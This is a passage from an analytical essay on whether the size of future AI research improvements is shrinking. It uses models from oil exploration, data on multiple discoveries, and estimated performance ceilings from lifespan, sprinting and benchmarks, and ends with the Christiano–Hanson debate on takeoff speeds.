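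Explorers sometimes find a large field late. They discovered the largest field in Algeria's Ghadames basin in 1956 and the second largest only in 1994, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Algeria and big discoveries* (2004). A late find like this doesn't always lead to more large fields. The discovery of Ormen Lange off Norway in 1997 raised hopes for other large structures in deep water, but the wells that followed were disappointing, and the Directorate cut its estimates in 2003.

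Experts have trouble estimating how much oil and gas is undiscovered, even with maps and wells, and nobody has a comparable map of undiscovered AI improvements. The US government's 1989 estimate of undiscovered oil was 33% below its 1981 estimate, and its estimate for gas was 41% lower. Norway's estimate rose by almost 40% between 2015 and 2017, mainly because geologists mapped a new part of the Barents Sea.

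### The largest remaining improvement in a research pool

Suppose a pool contains m improvements whose sizes have a Pareto distribution, with F̄(s) = s^(−α) for s ≥ 1. Let w now stand for the total research effort so far, and suppose researchers find any given improvement of size s at a rate of cs per unit of effort. The chance that they have missed it is then e^(−csw), as with an oil field.

The pool originally contained about m × s^(−α) improvements larger than s. The chance that researchers have missed any one of them is at most e^(−csw), so the expected number still undiscovered is at most

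m × s^(−α) × e^(−csw).

Setting this to 1 gives a simple estimate of the largest remaining improvement. With m = 1,000, α = 1 and c = 1, the estimate is about 174 for w = 0.01, 34 for w = 0.1 and 5 for w = 1.

These figures are somewhat too high, because the formula treats every improvement above s as if it were as hard to find as one of size s. The exact number comes from adding up the chances at each size:

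m × ∫ αx^(−α−1) e^(−cxw) dx, with the integral running from s to infinity.

Setting this to 1 lowers the estimates to 117, 24 and 3.8. The table compares them with the estimates under three other assumptions about detection, which correspond to β = 1/2, 0 and −1. An improvement of size 1 is equally easy to find in every column.

| Effort (w) | Rate proportional to size | Rate proportional to the square root of size | Same rate for all sizes | Rate inversely proportional to size |
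|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 117 | 645 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 157 | 905 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 11 | 368 | 1,000 |

If an improvement's size doesn't affect how hard it is to find, researchers remove large and small improvements at the same rate, so the largest remaining one shrinks only because the pool gets smaller. But if large improvements are harder to find, almost all of them stay in the pool.

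The comparison slightly favours the first column, because a rate that rises with size also produces more discoveries in total. But the gap is still large when the number of discoveries is equal. After researchers have found 50 of the 1,000 improvements, the largest one left is about 117 if the discovery rate is proportional to size and 950 if it is the same for all sizes. After 277 discoveries, the figures are 24 and 723.

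Search can also change the shape of the tail. If improvements are found at a rate proportional to their size s, the factor e^(−csw) eventually falls faster than any power of s, so the remaining improvements no longer have a Pareto tail. Their mean excess over any threshold is below 1/(cw), however heavy the original tail was. If all sizes are equally easy to find, the remaining improvements keep their original Pareto tail.

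If larger improvements are easier to find, adding researchers can therefore quickly shrink the largest remaining improvement, even when the distribution of improvement sizes has a heavy tail. With independent draws from a fixed Pareto distribution, adding researchers instead makes the next improvement larger.

The Pareto assumption may exaggerate how much there is to find. Kaufman reports that Davis and Chang fitted a Pareto tail to fields in the Denver basin and central Kansas, and judged the fit "wildly optimistic" about large fields. Other geologists disputed their method. A thinner tail would lower every figure in the table, but the columns would still differ for the same reason.

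### Whether large ideas are easier to find

A large oil field covers more ground than a small one, but it's less clear that a large idea offers a bigger target.

One reason to expect this is that large effects are easier to see. Random differences between training runs can hide a small gain, as they do in the nanoGPT speedrun, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. A change that halves the training time would be obvious from a single run.

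But this advantage has a limit. A change that makes training ten times as fast is hardly easier to notice than one that makes it twice as fast, because one run is enough to notice either. Suppose that, in the pool of 1,000, the detection rate rises with size up to 10 and then stays constant. The largest remaining improvement would be 905 for w = 0.01 and 368 for w = 0.1, instead of 117 and 24. With much more effort, at w = 1, it would be 3.8 in both cases. Visibility therefore better explains why researchers overlook small improvements than why they would find the very largest ones first.

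There may also be more ways to find a large idea. If a method works in many variations, researchers with different starting points can all find it without getting every detail right. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas with more near-copies received higher ratings, which weakly supports this, but proposing an idea for a web product is much easier than finding a better way to train a model.

Researchers also choose where to look. If they can tell in advance which problems offer large gains, they will work on those first, as geologists did in the Denver basin.

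But a large improvement may depend on earlier steps, as the smartphone did. If an improvement needs three separate parts, and researchers have so far had a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance that they have found all three is 0.1%. If the largest improvements need the most parts, their detection rate is lowest at the start and rises only as researchers find the parts.

Some improvements may also help only very large models. They would show no benefit in the speedrun, where the model is tiny. Adding a thousand researchers without the computing power for large runs would not make these improvements any easier to find.

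Testing whether larger discoveries are easier to find does not require knowing the tail of the size distribution. If all sizes were equally easy to find, discoveries would come in random order of size, whatever the distribution. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the 18 largest of the first 40 steps all came among the first 20, which random order would produce about once in 600 million tries. The first 20 steps account for about 92% of the total log speed-up over the 40, so the record looks very much like a creaming curve.

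Most of the early steps came from published techniques. Contributors could read which techniques had worked well elsewhere and try those first, so the order of the steps is evidence that people apply large known improvements before small ones. It is weak evidence of the order in which researchers discovered those improvements, so it doesn't show that large new ideas are easy to find.

A better test would track the sizes and dates of original discoveries within one narrow area, such as optimisers. Kaufman cites Adelman and colleagues, who found that mixing several groups of geologically similar fields can badly bias the estimate of β. Combining optimisers, training data and hardware in one list could cause the same problem, because researchers started work on them at different times.

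### Pools that refill

Economists who model new ideas as combinations of older ones would object to assuming a fixed pool. A discovery removes one idea from the pool, but it can add more than that by making new combinations possible.

Suppose the pool starts with m improvements and each discovery adds k new ones on average, with sizes drawn from the original distribution. If k is below 1, the pool still runs out after about m/(1 − k) discoveries. With m = 1,000 and k = 0.5, it lasts for about 2,000 discoveries instead of 1,000. If k is above 1, the pool grows on average as researchers draw on it.

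A growing pool does not have to contain larger improvements, because researchers may find the large new ones soon after they appear. Suppose each unit of effort adds r new improvements to the pool, and the detection rate is again proportional to size. For every size, the number of undiscovered improvements settles where additions equal discoveries. With α = 1, the expected number above s is then

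r/(2cs²),

so the largest remaining improvement is about √(r/(2c)). With r = 100 and c = 1, it settles at about 7. In this case the number of researchers makes no difference in the long run, because extra researchers add improvements as fast as they find them.

The result changes if new improvements arrive at a fixed rate per year, for example because faster chips make new methods practical. Extra researchers then find improvements faster but don't add new ones to the pool. If 100 improvements arrive each year and researchers supply one unit of effort a year, the largest remaining improvement again settles at about 7. With ten times as many researchers, it settles at about 2.2.

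Refilling also keeps the tail heavy. In both cases the expected number above s falls like s^(−2), which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of α + 1. Steadily removing large improvements makes the tail lighter than the original, but it is still heavier than the nearly exponential tail of a pool that never refills.

The pool of oil fields left to find in a basin has mostly refilled in jumps, such as when the railroad's land was released, and these had little to do with the number of wells drilled. In Barbados, sugarcane breeders opened a new pool themselves when they began to cross plants deliberately. The pool for AI research probably refills in both ways. New chips and larger computing budgets can make it practical to use methods that were not worth trying before, and researchers can combine each new method with older ones.

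In the later part of the speedrun, records came faster but the average step stopped shrinking. This is consistent with a pool of discoveries that researchers themselves refill. But noise would have hidden many smaller steps, which could also explain why the average stopped shrinking.

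## Reading crowding from simultaneous discoveries

We can judge indirectly how much of a pool of possible discoveries has been used up by counting how often two teams make the same discovery independently. If this happens often, researchers are repeating each other's searches, and few discoveries within their reach should be left. If it is rare, most of the pool is probably untouched.

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people make it independently, and a singleton if only one person makes it. Famous multiples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented, and evolution by natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed.

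### From multiples to missed discoveries

Suppose many teams each have a small chance of finding a given discovery, and λ is the expected number that find it. If the teams work independently, the number of finders has approximately a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody finds the discovery is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one team does is λe^(−λ). Among the discoveries that somebody makes, the share that are multiples is therefore

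(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)).

| Expected finders per discovery (λ) | Multiples, as a share of discoveries made | Share of possible discoveries still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |

When λ is small, the share of multiples is about λ/2. If 5% of a field's discoveries are multiples, λ is about 0.1, and the field has missed about 90% of what it could have found.

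Some studies count projects instead of discoveries. A team that has made a discovery has at least one independent rival with probability 1 − e^(−λ), which is about λ for small λ. If 5% of projects have a rival, λ is about 0.05, half as large as when 5% of discoveries are multiples.

Doubling the number of researchers doubles λ, which squares the share of improvements missed. That share falls only from 90% to 82% if λ starts at 0.1, but from 5% to 0.25% if λ starts at 3. If improvements have a Pareto tail with α = 1 and large ones are no easier to find than small ones, the largest remaining improvement is proportional to the number left. Doubling the researchers then shrinks it by about 10% when λ starts at 0.1 and by about 95% when λ starts at 3.

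A low λ could come from one team with a 10% chance of success or from a thousand teams with a chance of one in 10,000 each, so it doesn't show that few people are searching. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

### Lists of famous multiples

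The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples in 1922. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions do not depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

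By 1961, Robert Merton had collected 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that singletons, the discoveries made only once, are the cases that need explaining.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's list with a Poisson distribution. He imagined 1,000 people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. An average of one person reaches for each apple, so λ = 1, but several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for 368 of them.

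| Independent finders | Merton's multiples | Poisson model, 1,000 discoveries, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model matches the numbers of doubles, triples and quadruples well. It also weakens the argument for inevitability, because the same chance process that produces 264 multiples leaves 368 discoveries unmade. Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, notes that discovery by chance fits badly with the idea that the spirit of the times makes discoveries inevitable.

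But the fit is less impressive than it looks, because Merton listed only multiples, so the estimate of λ depends entirely on the relative numbers of doubles, triples and larger multiples. If λ is the same for every discovery, three times the number of triples divided by the number of doubles should equal λ, and so should four times the number of quadruples divided by the number of triples, and so on. Merton's counts give 0.85, 1.3, 1.8 and 8. The last figure is based on only 14 discoveries, but the steady rise suggests either that λ varies a lot between discoveries or that large multiples are more likely to be listed. In both cases, the model's figure of 368 singletons is too low, and scientists have surely made far more discoveries that nobody else made independently.

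Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that finders affect each other, because other researchers stop looking for a discovery once news of it spreads. They therefore preferred a distribution in which each find makes another less likely. Simonton's *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986) analysed their model. If news does have this effect, a count of multiples measures how many rivals finish before they hear about the first success, and a low count is compatible with many others who would have made the same discovery a year later.

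### Counts that include singletons

Estimating λ properly requires a sample of discoveries chosen without knowing which were multiples. The best one comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for races in which a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

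The formula for projects gives a λ of about 0.05, which would mean that structural biologists had missed 95% of the structures within their reach. But many of the other projects re-examined proteins whose structures were already known. The Protein Data Bank sorts its structures into about 30,000 clusters of similar proteins. If each cluster counts as one discovery, about 5% of discoveries are multiples and λ is about 0.11.

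Both estimates count only rivals who finished within a few months of each other, because a structure usually stays hidden for two to six months. The length of this window affects how long an idea would probably wait for a second finder. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* starts from a 2–3% chance that another team publishes the same idea during a project. If a project takes a year and the chance stays constant, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else would publish a given idea within 20 years. But Hill and Stein's figure of about 3% covers only the time between submission and publication. If that takes four months, the same calculation gives only a 16% chance.

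The review also covers three other ways of counting, which the table sets beside the protein data.

| Evidence | How often researchers duplicate each other | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% of projects beaten by another team | 0.05 |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | About 5% of projects in a race | 0.05 |
| 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% introduced by more than one paper in the same year | 0.11 |
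| US patent disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% of successful applications | 0.0004 |

The survey figure is an extrapolation. Hagstrom, who ran the survey, found that 1.2% of respondents had already been scooped on their current project, and New Things Under the Sun doubles this on the assumption that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects. The figure based on technical terms overstates independent discovery, because one author may have used the same new term in two papers. The patent figure is probably much too low, since an inventor who finds an existing patent has little reason to apply.

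Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, introduced an automated method for finding simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, as they do when they credit two teams with the same discovery. The method found 10,927 pairs, compared with 578 simultaneous discoveries in Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. The 10,927 pairs involve fewer than one in a thousand papers in PubMed, the medical research database he searched. But the method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible text cite them together, so it can't measure how common simultaneous discoveries are.

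Wars offer a different test because, when two scientific communities cannot communicate, neither can stop searching in response to the other's success. The share of one side's discoveries that the other also makes should then be 1 − e^(−λ). New Things Under the Sun reports a study of the First World War in which the titles of papers from opposing sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely worked on. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases fit a low λ, but the two sides may also have chosen different problems, each with a high λ for its own problems and a low λ for the other's.

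### Why a multiple may not indicate crowding

The simplest error is to define a discovery too broadly. Ogburn and Thomas listed five men with claims to the steamboat, but steamboats can combine many different engines, hulls and means of propulsion. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard's own account of his work, says critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. In AI, "training models to reason" would count as a discovery made many times, while a particular formula for updating the weights might have been discovered only once.

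A common cause can also make several teams ready at the same time. In 2020, more than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine because a new virus had appeared, and their number was no sign that vaccine research was running out of discoveries. A faster chip or a newly released model can have the same effect in AI. The resulting burst of multiples may come just after a pool has refilled, when most of its discoveries remain. Because their attempts are correlated, copies of one AI model could also keep making the same few discoveries and miss the rest of the pool.

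Leaks make multiples look more common than they are, since a team that has heard a rumour is not an independent finder. Secrecy and discouragement make them look rarer. Researchers who learn they have lost often abandon the work, and a company may never publish a method that a rival has announced. Hill and Stein could see finished projects that never appeared in a journal, but their main count leaves out teams that lost before depositing a structure. It also excludes very large proteins and races in which the two releases came less than two weeks apart.

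The most serious problem is that λ varies between discoveries. Suppose 10% of possible discoveries are obvious targets with λ = 3, and the other 90% attract almost nobody, with λ = 0.02. About 71% of the discoveries that researchers make will then be multiples. Someone who assumed a single λ would estimate it at 2.1 and conclude that only 12% of possible discoveries were missing, when 89% would be, nearly all from the neglected group. That group contains 90% of the possible discoveries but only about 16% of those made, so it lowers the share of multiples only from 84% to 71%.

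Hill and Stein find in *Race to the Bottom* that the protein projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most entrants. New Things Under the Sun reports that the most popular cluster in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. It also suggests that there might be a 10% chance each year that someone else publishes an important idea. At that rate, the chance that nobody else published it in 20 years would be only 12%.

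If researchers can recognise large improvements in advance, this crowding is a sign that few large ones are left, just as the biggest oil fields tend to be found first because they are easier to find. It is not evidence about improvements whose importance becomes clear only after someone has made them. New Things Under the Sun argues that these discoveries are the most likely to go a long time without a second finder. If the largest remaining AI improvement is one of them, the field could be far from finding it even when simultaneous discoveries are common.

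### Independent discovery and imitation in AI

One clear case of multiple discovery in machine learning dates from November 2016. Maddison, Mnih and Teh posted *The Concrete Distribution* on November 2, and Jang, Gu and Poole posted *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* on November 3. Both papers describe the same way to train neural networks that make random choices between separate options, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the other group discovered it independently. The one-day gap is less remarkable because both groups submitted their papers to the same conference, and a shared deadline can make discoveries that are months apart appear simultaneous.

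The reasoning models of January 2025 are a harder case. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that o1 performed better with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and with more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method.

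On January 20, 2025, a little over four months later, two Chinese companies released models that they reported as comparable to o1 on difficult mathematics. DeepSeek described its model in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Moonshot AI described its own in *Kimi k1.5*. Both companies used reinforcement learning with rewards based largely on whether the final answer was correct. Neither used a search through a tree of possible reasoning steps or a separate model to grade each step, two more complicated techniques that many researchers had expected to matter.

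The two companies probably worked out much of this independently of each other, since they published within days and neither had the other's paper to copy. But they were not independent of OpenAI. The DeepSeek paper credits the o1 models with being the first to improve performance by lengthening the reasoning. Knowing that an approach works, and roughly what it involves, makes a search much shorter. Text from OpenAI's models may also have helped. DeepSeek later said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text deliberately.

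DeepSeek might still have developed R1 without OpenAI's announcement. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, *DeepSeekMath* described a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that DeepSeek later used to train R1. Some overlap with OpenAI's work was therefore likely anyway, but we can't tell how long DeepSeek would have taken on its own. Counting the three models as three independent finds would thus exaggerate λ.

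A fairer estimate for AI would use Hill and Stein's design. It would start from a broad sample of methods, including obscure ones, and count how many laboratories had each method working before any of them made it public. Only the laboratories' internal records could show when each laboratory had a method working.

The four-month gap is better evidence of how long an inventor's lead lasts than of how many improvements remain to be found. If rivals can reproduce a method that quickly, its inventor's advantage is brief. But they could reproduce it just as quickly if nearly every other improvement were still undiscovered.

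## Allowing for a ceiling on improvement

With a ceiling, no draw can exceed a limit, x*, but researchers can keep drawing from the same distribution forever, whereas a pool runs down as they use up what is in it. The best draw approaches a fixed ceiling faster when more draws land near the top.

### How fast the distance shrinks

Suppose that near the ceiling

F̄(x) = ((x* − x)/c)^ν,

where c sets the scale and ν is a positive exponent. Krug uses this form with x* and c both equal to 1, so that ν = 1 means draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting F̄(x) to 1/N gives the usual estimate of the best draw, which lies below the ceiling by

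c × N^(−1/ν).

With ν = 1, ten times as many draws cut this distance tenfold. With ν = 4, they cut it only by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, and a tenfold cut takes 10,000 times as many draws.

If the current best is a distance d below the ceiling, a draw that beats it lands within s of the ceiling with probability (s/d)^ν. After the next record, the average distance left is dν/(ν + 1), so the expected improvement is d/(ν + 1). On average, a record closes half of the remaining distance when ν = 1 and a fifth when ν = 4.

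The table uses c = 1. Each cell gives the value at 1,000 draws, then at 1,000,000.

| ν | Distance to the ceiling | Expected next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 → 0.000001 | 0.0005 → 0.0000005 |
| 4 | 0.18 → 0.032 | 0.036 → 0.0063 |
| 10 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.046 → 0.023 |

With ν = 10, a thousandfold increase in draws halves the next improvement. With the Gompertz tail, which has no ceiling, the next improvement fell by 44% over the same range.

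The exponent ν measures how scarce near-optimal results are. With ν = 1, one draw in ten lands in the top tenth of the range, but with ν = 4 only one in 10,000 does. ν can be high when a good result requires several things to go right at once. If a method has four parts, and each independently falls short of its optimum by an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that the total shortfall is below a small d is proportional to d^4. A training method with many settings that all matter may well have a high ν, and extra researchers would then close the gap to the ceiling slowly.

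Some distributions with a ceiling thin out near it faster than any power of x* − x, so no value of ν fits them. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) points out that the best draw then follows the Gumbel law rather than the bounded Weibull. If F̄(x) is exp(−1/(x* − x)), for example, the distance from the best of N draws to the ceiling is about 1/ln N, and halving it requires squaring the number of draws.

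### When the ceiling is far away

A ceiling guarantees that the next improvement will eventually shrink, but it may still be growing today. Take efficiency multipliers with a Pareto tail (α = 2) that physical limits cut off at 100. When the current best is u, the expected next improvement is

u(100 − u)/(100 + u).

With a cut-off of 100, the next improvement averages 8 when the best multiplier so far is 10, peaks at 17 when the best is about 41, and falls to 5 when the best is 90. Researchers would need about 2,000 draws to reach the peak, or about 200,000 draws if the cut-off were 1,000. But the average improvement shrinks from the start as a percentage of the current best.

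Changing the unit from the multiplier to the share of compute saved can also create a ceiling. If multipliers have a Pareto tail with exponent α, the share saved has a bounded tail with ν = α.

### Estimating a ceiling from the best results

Under the bounded tail above, the average distance from the best draw to the ceiling is ν times the average lead over the runner-up. The thousand teams' best change has a multiplier of 3 and the runner-up has 2.5, a lead of 0.5, so a rough estimate of the ceiling is 3.5 if ν = 1, 5 if ν = 4 and 8 if ν = 10. We cannot tell from the top two results alone which ν is right. A long-standing record doesn't help either, because waits between records lengthen under every tail.

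Demographers have argued for years about whether human lifespan has a limit, and they have far more data than AI researchers do. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, studied 566 people who lived past 110 and whose ages had been carefully checked. They found no sign that survival changes with age after 110. The chance of living another year stays at about 47%, so remaining lifetimes are exponential, with a mean of 1.34 years and no upper limit.

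They were disputing a 2016 claim that the highest age at death each year had stopped rising at about 115. The researchers who made that claim replied in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018) that failing to reject an exponential tail does not prove that the tail is exponential. They also cited three other studies that had found limits between 114 and 128 years.

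The answers can differ this much because the estimated ceiling is very sensitive to the shape parameter, ξ. In the generalised Pareto distribution, ξ = −1/ν, and the ceiling lies β/|ξ| above the threshold. With a threshold of 110 and β = 1.4 years, the ceiling is 124 for ξ = −0.1, 138 for ξ = −0.05 and 180 for ξ = −0.02. The standard error of ξ with 566 lifetimes is about 0.04, so these ceilings can barely be distinguished from the data.

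The choice of threshold also matters. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) pools data from several countries.

| Youngest age included | Estimated limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | About 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | About 147 | 133 to over 180 |
| 110 | Over 180, if there is one | From about 131, with no upper end |

Death rates rise until at least age 105 and appear to level off by about 109. A curve fitted mostly to younger people extends the rise and so produces a limit on lifespan. Raising the age threshold removes this bias, but each extra year roughly halves the number of people left to study.

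Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, instead used a low threshold of 100, which gave them about 49,000 people in Belgium and the Netherlands. Their estimates of ξ, −0.135 and −0.114, correspond to a ν of about 7 and 9, and the median limit was just under 118 years in both countries. The errors are small, but Belzile and colleagues had warned against extrapolating from ages this low. The limit cannot apply to everyone, since the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment lived to 122.

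Robben and Kleinow also found that the limit varies between groups. Among widowed women of Belgian origin, it was 115.6 years for those in institutions at age 100 and 120.7 for those living alone. A whole population's ceiling is that of the group with the highest ceiling, which may have few members. The same would be true in AI if each approach to training had its own ceiling and researchers had barely tried the one with the highest.

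Incomplete data can also produce a false ceiling. The lifespan database includes only people who died between certain dates, so it misses anyone still alive at the end of that period. Rootzén and Zholud estimated a limit of 116.0 years from the Japanese data when they ignored this, but found no limit when they corrected for it.

Milholland and colleagues argue that the dispute has little practical importance, because even an unlimited exponential tail makes an age of 150 almost impossible. They suggest the term "effective limit" for an age that people have only a tiny chance of reaching. Whether a ceiling exists makes a moderate difference to the next improvement. In the table, the assumed average remaining lifetime at age 110 is 1.34 years, whatever the ceiling.

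| Ceiling | Chance that a 110-year-old outlives Calment | Average margin of the next record |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1 in 190,000 | 0.7 years |
| 147 | 1 in 55,000 | 0.9 years |
| None | 1 in 11,000 | 1.3 years |

The ceiling affects how often someone breaks the record much more than it affects the margin.

Estimates are more precise when many results are close to the ceiling. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, analysed 25,244 times by 5,618 male sprinters and put the fastest possible time at 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 is 0.02 seconds slower than that estimate. Their ξ of about −0.20 implies a ν of 5, so the next record should close a sixth of the gap on average, or about 0.003 seconds, which is too little to show up in times rounded to a hundredth. But their estimate applies only to current conditions,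 and better shoes or training could move the ceiling.

### Benchmarks, proofs and capability

Benchmark scores have a ceiling of 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

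In 14 months, the room for improvement on this score shrank from 95 percentage points to about 2. Over roughly the same period, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 167, close to its usual rate. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much capability can still improve. The index combines many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after one of them saturates, but it would also stop being informative if all of them did.

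Small gains near 100% can also be important. A system that cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.2% gains less than two percentage points but makes a tenth as many mistakes. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because a correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's corrections addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove where a ceiling is instead of estimating it from results. One example is sorting a list of n items by comparing two at a time. The items could be in any of n! orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any such method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which means at least 8,530 for 1,000 items.

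Insertion sort, which puts each item into its place in turn, can need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines shorter sorted lists, never needs more than 8,977, a 56-fold improvement. Mathematicians have proved that no method that relies on comparing items can beat merge sort's maximum by more than about 5%. This limit doesn't apply if the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, because a computer can then put each one directly into a numbered slot without making any comparisons.

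Claims about a limit on capability itself are much harder to assess. Some tasks clearly have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can do better than never losing. But nobody knows how good the best possible performance is for tasks such as designing drugs or running a company. Human performance isn't a ceiling in mathematics, even for systems that learn from human writing, as GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's conjectures show.

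Demographers' past predictions are a reason to be cautious about guesses about where a ceiling lies. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) cites work by Oeppen and Vaupel, who found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about 2.5 years per decade since 1840, repeatedly passing limits experts proposed. Life expectancy is an average, though, so its rise doesn't show that human lifespan has no limit.

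### If training efficiency had a floor

Training a model to a given level of performance must take some minimum amount of compute, which puts a ceiling on the efficiency multiplier. If the best current method uses 1,000 times the minimum, all future improvements multiplied together cannot exceed 1,000, or just under ten doublings. Each discovery would reduce the improvement left for later ones. Near the minimum, the expected next improvement would shrink in both raw and logarithmic units.

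AI progress could continue after efficiency stopped improving, because companies could still buy more computing power. The minimum compute needed for one level of performance also doesn't determine how much a higher level needs, or whether that level is possible.

The floor on compute is no higher than what existing methods use. The nanoGPT speedrun cut training time 35-fold, so the original method was far from the minimum time. Some of the gain came from code that used the chips better, so the number of calculations fell by less than that.

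Lower bounds are much weaker. Any method has to read the text it learns from, which takes at least one operation per token (a word or part of a word). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter, training the speedrun's model takes about 740 million operations per token. The true minimum could be almost anywhere between these figures. People learn language from far less text than large models use, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. But people also learn from their other senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution.

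The sizes of recent improvements are also evidence against a nearby ceiling with a low ν. If speedrun contributors were drawing from a fixed distribution of log speed-ups with a nearby ceiling and ν = 4, each record's expected step would be a fifth smaller than the one before, so steps would be about 500 times smaller after 28 records. The midpoints of records 22 to 41 and records 42 to 77 are 28 records apart, but the average step was slightly larger in the later group. However, steps too small to measure would never have reached the list. A high ν or a distribution that keeps improving would also fit.

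Individual parts of the training process may be closer to their limits. Muon, Soap and a related optimiser gave nearly equal speed-ups over AdamW in one of the earlier comparisons. Results bunch together like this near a ceiling when ν is low, so changing the optimiser alone may bring little further gain. But the three methods work in similar ways, and a different kind of optimiser might have a higher ceiling.

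## Working out whether more AI researchers shrink the next improvement

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects large jumps to be rare in fields where many people compete. If one idea could make a valuable product ten times better, someone in a crowded field has probably already found it, or at least a weaker version of it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the general argument that anyone who can build an impressive system today could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, though he puts the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

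Christiano's argument is about what other researchers have left to find, so it best fits a model where everyone draws from a shared pool of discoveries. If large discoveries are easier to find than small ones, many researchers working at once will remove the large ones first. The argument also works when draws have an upper limit and, more weakly, when their distribution has a thin tail. It fails for a fixed Pareto tail, where adding researchers doesn't change the expected percentage size of the next improvement.

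Crowding can also make progress look smoother without making any step smaller, so a smooth graph is not evidence that steps have shrunk. Suppose improvements arrive at random, at an average of n a year, and the steps in log performance follow a fixed exponential distribution. The standard deviation of a year's progress is then √(2/n) times its mean, which is 141% for one improvement a year and 14% for 100.

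Even if crowded fields have smaller steps, the crowd may not be the cause, because a field with many small, profitable improvements attracts more researchers than one with a few very hard ones. The result also depends on how one defines the field. Few people were working on aeroplanes before the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on transport.

### Hanson and the usual size of innovations

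The economist Robin Hanson also expects small steps, because most of the value of innovation in other fields comes from many small advances. He cites data showing that when each scientific paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines follow the same roughly lognormal distribution. Hanson expects recent machine learning papers to follow it too, but he does not show data for them. He says that an unusually uneven distribution would be evidence against his view.

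Even if machine learning lies on the curve, citations may hide differences in the size of advances. Researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field. Every field would then have the same citation distribution, however large its best discoveries were. Hanson raises this possibility but considers it unlikely. The patent estimates are a reason to take it more seriously, since financial returns had a much heavier tail than citations.

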